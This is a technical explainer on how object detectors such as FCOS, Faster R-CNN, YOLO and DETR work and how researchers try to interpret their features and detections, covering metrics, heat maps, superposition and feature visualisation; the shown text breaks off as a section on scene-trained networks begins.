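# Interpretability of object detection and localisation models

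## How a detector finds, classifies and localises objects

Object detection is the computer-vision task of finding every object of certain kinds in an image and stating where each one is. A detector takes an image and returns a list of detections, each consisting of a box (usually four coordinates), a class label such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driving systems, medical imaging and video surveillance use detectors, as do simpler applications such as counting vehicles or following the ball in a football match. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks. Their builders choose the network's layout and training images, but not the visual evidence that the trained network relies on. Interpretability research tries to identify the evidence behind each detection, including its label and the exact position of its box.

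An image classifier outputs one set of class scores for the whole image, so the question of why it answered "dog" concerns a single score. A detector computes scores for hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes and then discards almost all of them. *Fast R-CNN* (2015), which describes an early and influential detector, attributes the extra difficulty of detection compared with classification to localisation, because the system has to process many candidate locations and place the box accurately. For the same reasons, a question about a detector's output has to specify which detection it concerns, and whether it is about the label, the position of the box, or why the detector kept this box and discarded its neighbours.

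### One image, from pixels to boxes

Most detectors have a backbone that extracts features, a neck that combines them across scales, and a head that turns them into boxes and class scores. *FCOS* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector with few components, so it is a convenient example for tracing how a detector processes a whole image.

The backbone is a convolutional network. Each layer slides small learned filters across its input and outputs a feature map, a grid of activations with one channel per filter. Deeper layers have coarser grids, and each position in them depends on a larger patch of the image. FCOS takes three of these maps, at an eighth, a sixteenth and a thirty-second of the image's resolution. The neck, a feature pyramid network, mixes information from the coarser maps into the finer ones and adds two even coarser maps. For an image 800 pixels high and 1,024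 wide, the resulting five maps range from 100 × 128 positions down to 7 × 8, with 256 channels at every position. FCOS uses the finer maps to detect small objects and the coarser ones to detect large objects.

The head is a small stack of convolutional layers that runs over all five maps. At each position it outputs 80 class scores, one for each class in the dataset, and the four distances from that position to the left, top, right and bottom sides of a box. The five maps have about 17,000 positions in total, so one image yields well over a million class scores.

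There is one more output. In training, FCOS treats positions throughout an object's box as examples of that object, and Tian and colleagues noticed that positions near the edge tend to produce poor boxes. They therefore added a branch that predicts "centre-ness":

$$\sqrt{\frac{\min(l,r)}{\max(l,r)}\times\frac{\min(t,b)}{\max(t,b)}}$$

Here $l, t, r, b$ are the distances from a position to the left, top, right and bottom edges of the box. For example, if a person's box runs from (30, 6) at the top left to (78, 86) at the bottom right, a position at (52, 44) has distances 22, 38, 26 and 42, and a centre-ness of 0.87. A position at (36, 44), close to the left edge, has distances 6, 38, 42 and 42, and a centre-ness of 0.36. The final score is the class score times the centre-ness, so a "person" score of 0.8 at both positions becomes about 0.70 at the first and 0.29 at the second.

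FCOS drops every position whose class score is 0.05 or less and converts the distances predicted at the remaining positions into boxes. Dozens of positions on one person produce almost the same box, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every lower-scoring box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the remaining boxes.

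NMS measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Boxes with corners (0, 0, 10, 10) and (2, 0, 12, 10) share an 8 × 10 strip, which is 80 square pixels. Together they cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120. Their IoU is 80/120, or 0.67, so NMS with a threshold of 0.5 deletes the lower-scoring box. With a threshold of 0.7, both would stay. This step does not use the image. It can delete a correct detection because its box overlaps another, and a heat map of the image will not reveal that.

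### How researchers score detectors

IoU also helps determine whether a detection is correct. A detection counts as a true positive if its label is right and its IoU with a box drawn by a human annotator exceeds a threshold. A second detection of the same object counts as an error. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold varies.

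In a simple example, the test images contain two dogs and the detector returns three "dog" detections, which are right, wrong and right in order of decreasing confidence. Precision is 1 when the first dog is found and 2/3 when the second is, so AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.83. Averaging AP over classes gives mean average precision (mAP), though many papers call this AP too, and most report it on a scale of 0 to 100.

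COCO (Common Objects in Context) is the standard benchmark. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) reports that it has 118,000 training images and 5,000 validation images, with an average of 7 objects per image and up to 63. COCO's main AP score averages over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95, so it rewards tight boxes. AP50 and AP75 each use a single threshold, 0.50 and 0.75 respectively. The pair of boxes above, with an IoU of 0.67, would match under AP50 but not under AP75.

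The early papers report results on PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 classes. CrowdHuman is a dataset of crowds, with about 23 people per image and separate boxes for each person's head, visible part and full body. It breaks the assumption behind NMS that heavily overlapping boxes belong to the same object. Two people, one behind the other, can have full-body boxes with an IoU above 0.5, and NMS will then delete a correct detection of the second person.

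### Two stages: Faster R-CNN

Earlier detectors used a separate, hand-engineered algorithm to suggest regions that might contain an object, then ran a network on each region. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) moved the suggestion step into the network. Its first stage, the region proposal network, proposes boxes around areas that seem to contain an object of any kind. The second stage uses the features inside each box to assign a class and refine the box.

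The first stage works with anchors, which are reference boxes of fixed shapes. Ren and colleagues used three sizes and three aspect ratios, which makes nine anchors at each position of the feature map and roughly 20,000 for an image of 1,000 × 600 pixels. For each anchor the network outputs a score for "object" against "not object" and four offsets $(t_x, t_y, t_w, t_h)$ that turn the anchor into a box:

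$$x = x_a + t_x w_a,\quad y = y_a + t_y h_a,\quad w = w_a e^{t_w},\quad h = h_a e^{t_h}$$

The subscript $a$ marks the anchor's centre, width and height. For example, an anchor centred at (50, 50), 40 wide and 80 high, might have offsets (0.1, −0.05, ln 1.2, 0). The centre moves right by 0.1 × 40 = 4 and up by 0.05 × 80 = 4 (y increases downwards in images), to (54, 46). The width grows by a factor of 1.2 to 48 and the height stays at 80. The corners are then (30, 6) and (78, 86), which give the same box around the person as before. Because the shifts are in units of the anchor's size, an offset of 0.1 is the same relative correction for a distant pedestrian and for a bus that fills the frame.

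In training, anchors are labelled by their IoU with the annotated boxes. An anchor is a positive example if its IoU with an annotated box is above 0.7, or if it has the highest IoU of any anchor with that box. It is a negative example if its IoU with every annotated box is below 0.3. Anchors that are neither positive nor negative are left out of training. The anchor in the worked example has an IoU of 0.76 with the final box, so it would be positive. At test time, NMS with a threshold of 0.7 cuts the proposals to about 2,000, and in the main experiments the 300 highest-scoring ones go on to the second stage.

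Ren and colleagues also switched off the two outputs of the proposal stage, the object scores and the box offsets, one at a time, which gives some evidence of how separable "what" and "where" are. With a fixed second stage and 300 proposals, mAP on PASCAL VOC 2007 was 56.8. Without the offsets, so that the raw anchors served as proposals, it fell to 52.1. Without the object scores, 100 randomly chosen proposals gave an mAP of 44.6, compared with 55.1 for the 100 top-scoring ones. Each output carries information that the other lacks, so explaining why the score is high does not necessarily explain the position of the box.

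With the larger of the two backbones Ren and colleagues use, each proposal depends on a patch of the image 228 pixels across, yet the network can output boxes larger than that. They note that an object's rough extent can often be inferred from its middle alone. This matters when reading heat maps, because the evidence for a box's left edge may lie away from that edge.

### One stage: YOLO, FCOS and their relatives

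*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, a detector that drops the proposal stage. YOLO divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid, and the cell that contains an object's centre is used to detect that object. Each cell outputs two boxes, a confidence for each box, and one set of class probabilities, which comes to 98 boxes for the whole image. In training, the target for the confidence is the IoU between the predicted box and the true one, or zero if the cell holds no object. At test time YOLO multiplies the confidence by the class probability, so a low score for "dog" can mean either that the object is probably not a dog or that it probably is one but the box fits badly.

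YOLO processed 45 images per second at 63.4 mAP on PASCAL VOC, while Faster R-CNN with its larger backbone processed 5 per second. But YOLO struggled with small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds, because each cell can hold only one class and two boxes. NMS was less important than in the R-CNN line but still added 2 to 3 points of mAP. YOLO's last layers connect every output to the entire image, and Redmon and colleagues credit this access to context for YOLO making fewer than half as many background errors as Fast R-CNN. These connections also mean that pixels far from the box can affect a detection, and an explanation should show whether they do in a given case.

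Later one-stage detectors differed in whether they used anchors. SSD, RetinaNet and the second and third versions of YOLO did. Anchors work well but need tuning, and they are numerous. Tian and colleagues counted more than 180,000 in one anchor-based pyramid for an image with a shorter side of 800 pixels. *One-Stage Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the development of detectors without anchors. CornerNet (2018) represented an object as a pair of corners and had to match the corners that belonged together. CenterNet (2019) represented an object as its centre point plus a size, and FCOS predicted a box at every position.

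In FCOS, a position can lie inside two objects at once, which makes it ambiguous which object it should predict. A later version of *FCOS* (2019) reported that 23.2% of positive positions were ambiguous in this way without the pyramid. The pyramid reduced this to 7.1%, because overlapping objects usually differ in size and so go to different levels. With the same NMS threshold, FCOS slightly outperformed RetinaNet on COCO (36.3 AP against 35.9), which showed that anchors are convenient but not necessary.

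### Detection transformers: DETR

All the designs so far produce many near-duplicate detections of each object and then remove the extras. Carion and colleagues built DETR, the detection transformer, to output each object once. A transformer is a network of attention layers, each of which updates every element of a set with a weighted sum of information from other elements. The layer computes the weights from the elements themselves.

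DETR begins with an ordinary convolutional backbone. An encoder of six attention layers then lets every position of the feature map exchange information with every other. A decoder, also of six layers, starts from 100 object queries, learned vectors that are the same for every image. In each decoder layer, the queries exchange information with each other and collect features from the encoded image. A small network then converts each query into a box and a class, or into the class "no object". *MDETR* (2021), which builds on DETR, describes the queries as slots to fill, and the number of slots caps how many objects the model can detect at once.

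The decisive part is the training rule. Given $N$ predictions $\hat{y}$ and a list of annotated objects $y$, padded with "no object" up to length $N$, training looks for the one-to-one assignment $\sigma$ with the lowest total cost:

$$\hat\sigma = \arg\min_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}\big(y_i,\hat y_{\sigma(i)}\big)$$

For a real object, the matching cost is a box term minus the probability that the query gave to the correct class. The box term combines the distance between coordinates with a variant of IoU. The Hungarian algorithm finds the assignment with the lowest total cost. The loss then trains each matched query to predict its object and all the other queries to predict "no object". If two queries both produce a fine box around the same cat, only one is matched to it and the other is penalised, whereas FCOS would have rewarded both.

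This is why DETR needs no NMS. *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) gives the usual account: the loss favours one prediction per object, and the attention between queries can learn to suppress the rest. Carion and colleagues tested it by running NMS on the predictions after each decoder layer. It helped after the first layer, where a single round of attention had not been enough for the outputs to take account of each other. The benefit shrank with depth, and after the last layers NMS slightly lowered AP, since it deleted correct detections. That is the pattern one would expect if the queries sort out duplicates among themselves. It also moves a piece of the explanation. In FCOS, "why is there no second box here?" has an answer in an explicit rule, and in DETR the answer is somewhere in the interaction of 100 vectors. (Carion and colleagues also plotted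 the decoder's attention, which falls mostly on extremities such as heads and legs, though attention weights alone do not establish what an output depends on.)

On COCO, DETR and a Faster R-CNN that Carion and colleagues had strengthened with longer training both scored 42.0 AP. DETR did better on large objects (61.1 against 53.4) but worse on small ones (20.5 against 26.6). It also took 500 passes through the training data, compared with 109 for the Faster R-CNN. *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023) reviews later variants designed to speed up training and improve detection of small objects.

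### Detectors prompted with text

A detector trained on COCO recognises only 80 classes, which do not include wheelbarrows. Open-vocabulary detectors take the class names as an input. *Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) extends a descendant of DETR in this way, with changes to every part of the network. One backbone extracts image features and a second extracts features for each word of the prompt. The neck lets the two sets of features attend to each other. The model then scores each image position, of which there are typically more than 10,000, by its largest dot product with any word's features. It uses the 900 highest-scoring positions to initialise the queries. The decoder refines the queries with attention to both image and text, and a finished query's class scores are its dot products with the words' features. For the prompt "cat, table", the output is a set of boxes,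 each tied to one of those words.

The larger version reached 52.5 AP on COCO without training on any COCO images, compared with 40.2 for a standard Faster R-CNN that had trained on them. Liu and colleagues call this "zero-shot" because the model did not train on the test dataset's own training images. The term is generous, since the model had trained on other large detection datasets that label many of the same everyday things, such as people and cars. Fine-tuning on COCO raised the figure to 62.6.

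The prompt is a second input that can explain an output. Changing a word can change both which positions become queries and how they score. When a prompt lists many categories in a row, their names can also interfere with each other, so Liu and colleagues added masks that block attention between unrelated names while the text backbone computes its features.

Florence-2, a vision-language model from Microsoft, treats detection as text generation. It outputs a sequence of label words and location tokens, where each location token stands for one of 1,000 steps along the image's width or height. It has no candidate boxes to filter and does not use NMS. It also lacks a ready-made confidence score for each box, which makes most explanation methods harder to apply because they work by tracking such a score.

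### The designs in use in 2026

None of these families has displaced the others. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) calls Faster R-CNN, by then more than ten years old, a leading choice for tasks that need high accuracy, such as driving, medical imaging and surveillance. *LipSSD* (2026), on making detectors robust to adversarial images, still uses SSD and FCOS as its test models. Work on detection transformers also continues. In *Beyond Hungarian*, Qiu, Li and Long (2026) replaced the explicit assignment in the matching step with a learned one and report that this cut matching time by more than half. An explanation method that works for only one family therefore does not cover many of the detectors in use.

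### What an explanation of a detection is

Explanations are usually heat maps (or saliency maps), image-sized maps of how much each region contributes to an output. Producing one is a form of attribution, which assigns shares of an output to parts of the input or to internal features. For a detector, the map should be instance-specific, so in a picture of three dogs it should explain the detection of one particular dog rather than "dog" in general.

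Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025), in *Explaining What Machines See*, say that researchers developed saliency methods primarily for classifiers and that work on detectors is still limited. Their Google Scholar search for "Explainable AI" and "Object Detection" found 1,070 articles from 2022 and 3,680 from 2024. Work on explaining detectors could still be limited despite these counts, because the search also returns articles that only mention both phrases.

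A heat map can be judged on faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model uses, and on plausibility, which is how reasonable it looks to a person. If a detector recognises boats largely by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water, which looks wrong to a person. A map that outlines the hull would look more plausible but would misrepresent what the detector uses. People can judge plausibility by eye, but testing faithfulness requires an experiment on the model.

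Much of the literature reports results on three tests. Two of them alter the image and track the detection's score. Because the detector returns a new list of detections for every altered image, the experimenter has to decide which one, if any, matches the original detection.

Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image, restores pixels in the order the saliency map ranks them, most important first, and records the detection's score at each step. The metric is the area under the curve of score against pixels restored, usually between 0 and 1. Higher is better because the score should rise early if the map is good.

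Deletion starts from the full image and removes pixels in the same order, most important first. Here a lower area under the score curve is better, because the score should drop sharply as soon as the important pixels are gone.

The pointing game checks whether the hottest point of the heat map lies on the object, which usually means inside its annotated box or outline. The score is the share of objects that pass this check.

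Insertion and deletion are meant to measure faithfulness, though researchers dispute how well they do so, because half-erased images look unlike anything in the training data. The pointing game is closer to a measure of plausibility, because it compares the map with a human annotation without running the model again. The boat detector's faithful map would fail the pointing game because its highest value is on the water, not the boat.

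## Why the internal features are hard for people to read

A heat map links a detection to pixels and skips the layers in between. Reading the features inside the network, much as a programmer reads the variables of a program, would be more direct, but so far this has worked only in part. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes research on backbones as still at an early stage and mostly aimed at their top layers. Some obstacles exist in any image network, and detectors have several more.

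### One feature map serves many detections

In a street scene, a detector can use the same feature map to detect a car, a cyclist and a distant traffic light. FCOS computes all its class scores and boxes from the same 256 channels, and no channel is reserved for a particular class or object.

The sharing between classes goes back to R-CNN, the ancestor of Fast R-CNN and Faster R-CNN, which Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*. R-CNN cut about 2,000 proposed regions out of each image and ran a convolutional network on each one to get 4,096 features. It then multiplied those features by a separate set of weights for each class. All classes shared everything before that multiplication, so adding a class took little extra computation. The sharing also means that a high value in one feature does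 not indicate any class on its own, because its effect depends on each class's weight for it and on what the other 4,095 features contribute.

R-CNN computed features separately for each region, whereas its successors compute them once for the whole image. A unit in R-CNN's last convolutional layer depended on a patch 195 pixels across, nearly the full width of the 227-pixel input. In a whole-image feature map, a single position that depends on a patch of that size can mix evidence from several neighbouring objects.

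### Class and box come from the same features

A detector's class scores and box coordinates draw on the same features but can depend on different properties of the object. Cao and Johnson (2021) tested this in *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors* using style transfer, which repaints an image in a different texture. They repainted only the pixels inside an object's annotated outline, then ran RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN on the original and repainted images for all the objects in COCO's validation set.

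The probability of the correct class fell significantly for objects of every size. The box's IoU with the annotated box changed much less and sometimes rose slightly, perhaps because repainting sharpened the object's edges. So the label depends on texture far more than the box does. A channel that responds to fur could be essential to the label "dog" but nearly irrelevant to where the box goes, and its activation doesn't show which output depends on it.

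### The neck mixes scales

To find the features behind a detection, a person first has to choose a level of the feature pyramid. *G-CAME* (2023), which describes a heat-map method for detectors, includes a guide to choosing layers in Faster R-CNN because the pyramid has four branches for objects of different sizes. The neck also mixes coarse maps into finer ones, so a high value on a fine map might come from a local edge or from something much larger around it.

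Findings about a class at one level may also not hold at another. In Cao and Johnson's repainting experiment, the drop in class probability grew sharply with object size. Texture therefore seems to matter more for detecting a dog that fills the frame than for detecting one in the distance.

### A unit can respond to unrelated things

Even at the right level and for the right detection, a single channel may have no single meaning. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the ideal case as one interpretable property per neuron, but real networks often fall short of this. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. In R-CNN, for example, one unit in the last convolutional layer responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots.

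Other image networks have similar units. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* shows one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, although cats and cars have no known property in common. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) found a neuron in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, that responds to both circles and squares but only weakly to triangles. Mixing can also happen between one layer and the next. *Superposition through Active Learning lens* (2024) recounts a case from *Zoom In* (2020), an early study of the connections between neurons. One layer had a fairly clean car detector, and the next layer spread the car information over several neurons that mainly detected dogs.

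The leading explanation is superposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as the hypothesis that a network must represent $M$ concepts with $D$ neurons, where $M \gg D$. There are too few neurons for each concept to have its own, so the network represents a concept as a direction, a pattern of activation across several neurons.

For example, suppose two neurons have to represent three properties, and training has assigned them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first property is present, the neurons' activations are (1, 0). A later layer can recover each property by multiplying each activation by the matching component of that property's direction and adding the results. This gives 1 for the first property and −0.5 for each of the others. If the layer then sets negative values to zero, as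 many networks do, the result is exactly right. If the first two properties occur together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the layer gets 0.5 instead of 1 for each of them, an error called interference. The network therefore loses little if the properties seldom occur together, but a person watching the first neuron sees a value that changes with all three.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small networks in which polysemantic neurons formed alongside neurons that respond to a single feature in the same layer, as happens in real networks. It notes that InceptionV1, an image classifier, has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers. Superposition would predict this, since a high-level property such as a floppy ear is rarer than a simple edge. Detectors take their feature maps largely from the later layers of the backbone, so polysemanticity may affect them more than the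 average across all layers would suggest.

Superposition is still a hypothesis about real networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* predicts that the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons will carry over from toy networks, but is much more tentative about the geometry. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity and says that superposition may cause only some of the polysemantic neurons seen in practice.

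### Most candidates never reach the output

A strongly active channel may have contributed to one of the many candidate detections that the score threshold or NMS removed. Someone comparing the feature map with the final detections would then find nothing that corresponds to that channel.

Deleting candidates also breaks the usual way of tracing an output back to the image. Many methods use gradients, which measure how much an output changes when a pixel changes slightly. But if a pixel change raises a candidate's score from 0.03 to 0.04 and the threshold is 0.05, the list of detections stays the same. Cao and Johnson point out that thresholding and NMS block the gradient between the list and the pixels, so methods built for classifiers cannot be applied directly to detectors.

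### Early pictures of detector features

Researchers were turning features back into pictures before neural networks became the main approach to detection. Many detectors at the time used HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), a hand-designed descriptor that divides an image patch into cells and records how strongly brightness changes in each direction within each one. A person could know how every number was defined and still not tell what a descriptor depicted. The standard diagram, called a glyph, draws each cell as a small star of lines.

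Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, wanted to know why a well-known HOG detector, the deformable parts model (DPM), reported a car in a patch of sea water. Their method uses two dictionaries, which they learned together from millions of image patches. $U$ contains small grey-scale picture elements and $V$ contains the matching HOG elements. The learning step looks for dictionaries in which one set of coefficients $\alpha$ reconstructs both the image $x$ and its descriptor $\phi$:

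$$x \approx U\alpha, \qquad \phi \approx V\alpha$$

To invert a new descriptor, the method finds the coefficients that reconstruct it from $V$, with a penalty that keeps most of them at zero:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_\alpha \|V\alpha-\phi\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\alpha\|_1$$

The picture is then $U\alpha^*$. For example, if the descriptor is best rebuilt as 0.7 of one HOG element plus 0.3 of another, the picture is 0.7 of the first element's image plus 0.3 of the second's. An earlier version of the work, *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (2012), reported that this took under two seconds per descriptor.

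The detector confidently mistook a patch of sea for a car, and the image reconstructed from the patch's HOG descriptor did look like a car. Reconstructions of other confident false alarms also looked like the objects the detector had reported, including buses labelled as chairs and cherries labelled as people.

To check whether the pictures were informative, Vondrick and colleagues showed online workers reconstructions of 2,000 object windows and asked them to pick one of 20 categories for each. The workers were right 38% of the time with paired dictionaries and 19% with glyphs, compared with 5% for guessing. Computer-vision PhD students scored only 23% on glyphs. A cruder inversion method, which averaged similar-looking windows from a database, matched the original pixels more closely than paired dictionaries did, but workers were right only 28% of the time with it.

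In a second experiment, people replaced the detector's classifier. For each of several categories, Vondrick and colleagues took about 5,000 windows from among DPM's top detections, of which around 20% were correct. Workers saw only the HOG reconstruction of each window and judged whether it contained the object. Each window's score was the average over 25 workers, and these scores were used to draw precision-recall curves for comparison with DPM on the same windows. Workers tied with DPM on cars and were slightly better on chairs. Cats left the most room for improvement over DPM. Workers did slightly worse than DPM at detecting people, possibly because humans readily see figures in abstract drawings. When workers judged chairs from the original photographs instead, they were nearly perfect.

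Vondrick and colleagues conclude that HOG discards too much information, and that DPM probably came close to the best performance possible with it. The gap between photographs and reconstructions is strong evidence that information was lost, but some of it was lost in the reconstruction. A much slower algorithm, which built a picture from triangles over several days, recovered fine detail that the paired dictionaries missed. The dictionaries can also add content. When trained on colour images, they often gave grass and sky the right colours, although HOG does not explicitly encode colour. The colours came from those that usually accompany such textures in photographs, and a car-like outline in the sea could partly have the same cause.

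Better features did improve detection, as predicted. On PASCAL VOC 2007, R-CNN scored 54.2 mAP without box correction, compared with 33.7 for DPM with HOG, though R-CNN was also pre-trained on a large classification dataset. But R-CNN's features were learned, so their entries, unlike HOG's, had no predefined meaning.

### Ranking image regions by one unit

Girshick and colleagues used a simple method to find out what a learned unit responds to. They treated the unit as if it were a detector, computed its activation on about 10 million regions from held-out images, sorted the regions by activation, removed near-duplicates with non-maximum suppression (NMS) and displayed the top ones. They did not average the regions, because averaging would blur together the different things a unit responds to.

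This is how Girshick and colleagues found the unit that responds to both dog faces and dot arrays. Other units responded to people, text, red blobs, shiny reflections, or triangular structures with windows. They took this to suggest that the network combines a few class-specific features with many general ones for shape, texture, colour and material.

Training on detection data raised mAP from 44.2 to 47.3 with features from the last convolutional layer, and from 44.7 to 54.2 with features from the final layer before the class weights. This suggests that most of the adaptation to detection took place in the later layers, while the convolutional features remained largely those of a general image classifier.

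The display for each unit shows 16 of the 10 million regions, or about 0.00016%. It shows what activates the unit most strongly but gives little information about moderate activations, which are far more common. It also does not show how later layers use the unit. Comparing units systematically with named concepts addresses part of this problem but requires labelled images.

### Synthesising images for newer detectors

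Activation maximisation is the search for the input that most strongly activates a unit or an output. *DORA* (2022) uses the term for both searching real images, as Girshick and colleagues did, and generating artificial ones. To generate an image, researchers usually start from noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the activation. Without constraints, this tends to produce noise that activates the unit but means nothing to a person, so they add constraints such as blurring, or small random shifts and rotations between steps.

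These constraints create an ambiguity similar to that of the HOG dictionaries. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of the technique, warns that when the method has a strong built-in bias towards natural images, it is unclear whether a visible feature comes from the network or from the bias.

*Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) applied activation maximisation to DPM and recovered finer details than the paired dictionaries had, such as the wheels of a bicycle. The method worked directly on the detector's score, which reflects evidence both for and against an object.

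Cao and Johnson extended the approach to RetinaNet, FCOS, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, a version of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object. They chose a set of labelled boxes and generated an image in which the detector would find exactly those objects. Since thresholding and NMS block the gradient, they alternated between two steps. The first sets a target $Z$ for the raw outputs. The candidates that best overlap the chosen boxes get the desired labels and positions, any other candidate that would survive filtering gets the label "background", and all the rest keep their current values. The second step changes the image $I$ slightly to bring the raw outputs $\Phi(I)$ closer to the target, with a term $R$ that favours natural-looking images:

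$$\min_I \; \lambda\, d\big(Z,\Phi(I)\big) + R(I)$$

After 1,000 rounds, the images contained recognisable shoes, wheels and faces. Cao and Johnson then optimised images for only some of Mask R-CNN's outputs. Images optimised for class alone contained scattered object parts with no clear structure, while those optimised for the box alone contained blobs in the right places with a rough outline, such as a bird's body and beak. These results agree with the repainting experiment.

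They also tested each detector on the images made for the others, using 1,000 sets of boxes from COCO. Faster R-CNN scored 94.8 AP on its own images, and Mask R-CNN scored 86.1 on the same images. Faster R-CNN scored only 54.6 on images made for FCOS. The two related detectors appear to use similar cues, but an image showing what FCOS responds to is a poor guide to what Faster R-CNN responds to.

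Cao and Johnson also raised the class score of a single anchor while leaving the rest of the image unconstrained. Other objects appeared anyway, such as broccoli near a carrot, or a bed and a couch near a cat. They repeated this 1,000 times per class and ran the detector on the resulting images. People appeared near more than 20% of beds, but beds rarely appeared near people. Surfboards tended to be below people and umbrellas above them. Because the procedure rewarded only the anchor's score and a natural look, the extra objects probably raise that score. The detector may not need them in a real photograph, where the carrot itself is clearly visible.

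Feature inversion shows how much of an image survives at a given layer. Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues applied it to DETR in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024). They split the model into backbone, encoder, decoder and prediction head, and trained a separate network for each part to reconstruct that part's input from its output. Running these networks in reverse order turns the features at any stage back into an image.

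Images reconstructed from DETR's features were already blurry after the backbone. In later stages, the background faded, colours shifted and objects took on more typical shapes. When Rathjens and colleagues recoloured objects in the input, the reconstructions from the encoder shifted back towards the usual colours. Reconstructions from a vision transformer (ViT) trained to classify images kept colour and fine detail throughout.

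The typical colours and shapes in images reconstructed from DETR's features may come partly from the inverting networks, because a network trained to minimise pixel error fills these in whenever its input leaves the real ones uncertain. They are therefore not enough to show that DETR discards whatever it does not need for detection. Pixel error is also a poor measure of what information remains. From the decoder onwards, the reconstructions showed recognisable objects even though their pixel error was higher than that of a plain average of all the images.

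### Can people predict what a feature responds to?

In all of this work, researchers looked at pictures and decided what they meant. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's interpretations are right. The study compared six vision transformers: two supervised models, trained on labelled images, and four foundation models, trained on large general datasets for reuse in many tasks. Of the foundation models, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. (Grounding DINO is named after a different DINO, the descendant of DETR.) The study collected over 15,000 responses and analysed the 13,400 from the 377 participants who passed its quality checks.

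In earlier studies, people usually saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it. Colin and colleagues found that people can often answer by elimination. When they replaced the strong examples with uninformative ones, participants were right 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, rather than the expected 50%.

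They therefore used two tasks without answer options. To avoid polysemantic neurons, they tested directions in each model's final features. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to separate mixed properties, had found these directions. For each direction, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heat maps showing where it was active in the photographs.

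The first task, localisability, was to click where the feature would be active in a new image. The score is the clicked pixel's percentile rank by heat-map value, rescaled so that a pixel of average value scores 0.5. For example, if the average value is at the 60th percentile and the click is at the 90th, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 0.875.

In the second task, semanticity, people described the feature in writing and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A model that compares text with images scored how plausible each description was (chance level was 0.19), and a language model measured how well different people's descriptions agreed.

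| Model | Training | Localisability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | supervised | 0.80 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | supervised | 0.86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | foundation | 0.71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | foundation | 0.80 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | foundation | 0.80 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | foundation | 0.71 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

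All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on localisability, plausibility and agreement. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to these scores, as they were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on localisability and agreement. A researcher's feeling of having understood a unit may be just as unreliable, so the earlier pictures also call for caution.

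The size of the gap depends on the heat-map method. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a different method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 0.064 to 0.014. They also argue that the gap does not reflect a trade-off with capability, because interpretability did not correlate significantly with performance on three vision tasks. With only six models, this is weak evidence against a trade-off. The correlations for classification and segmentation were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, and a real trade-off could easily produce such values. The strongest predictor of interpretability was locality. People did better with features active in a small area than with features spread over much of the image.

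Colin and colleagues tested only the final features of general vision models. People use such models as backbones for detectors, so the result is relevant here. But a detector also has a neck that combines features from different scales and a head that produces boxes, and training on detection data may change the backbone's features. The study did not measure whether those changes make the features easier or harder for people to read.

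## Testing internal units and directions for parts and concepts

Participants in Colin and colleagues' study described features in their own words. A stricter test compares a feature with labels that people drew beforehand, so that a unit counts as a wheel unit only if it is active on wheels and mostly inactive elsewhere. Even a perfect match does not show whether the detector uses the feature. To test that, an experimenter has to change the feature and see whether the detection changes.

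### Object units in a network trained on scenes

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a convolutional network trained on 2.4 million photographs. Each photograph was labelled with one of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery, but not with the objects in it or their locations.

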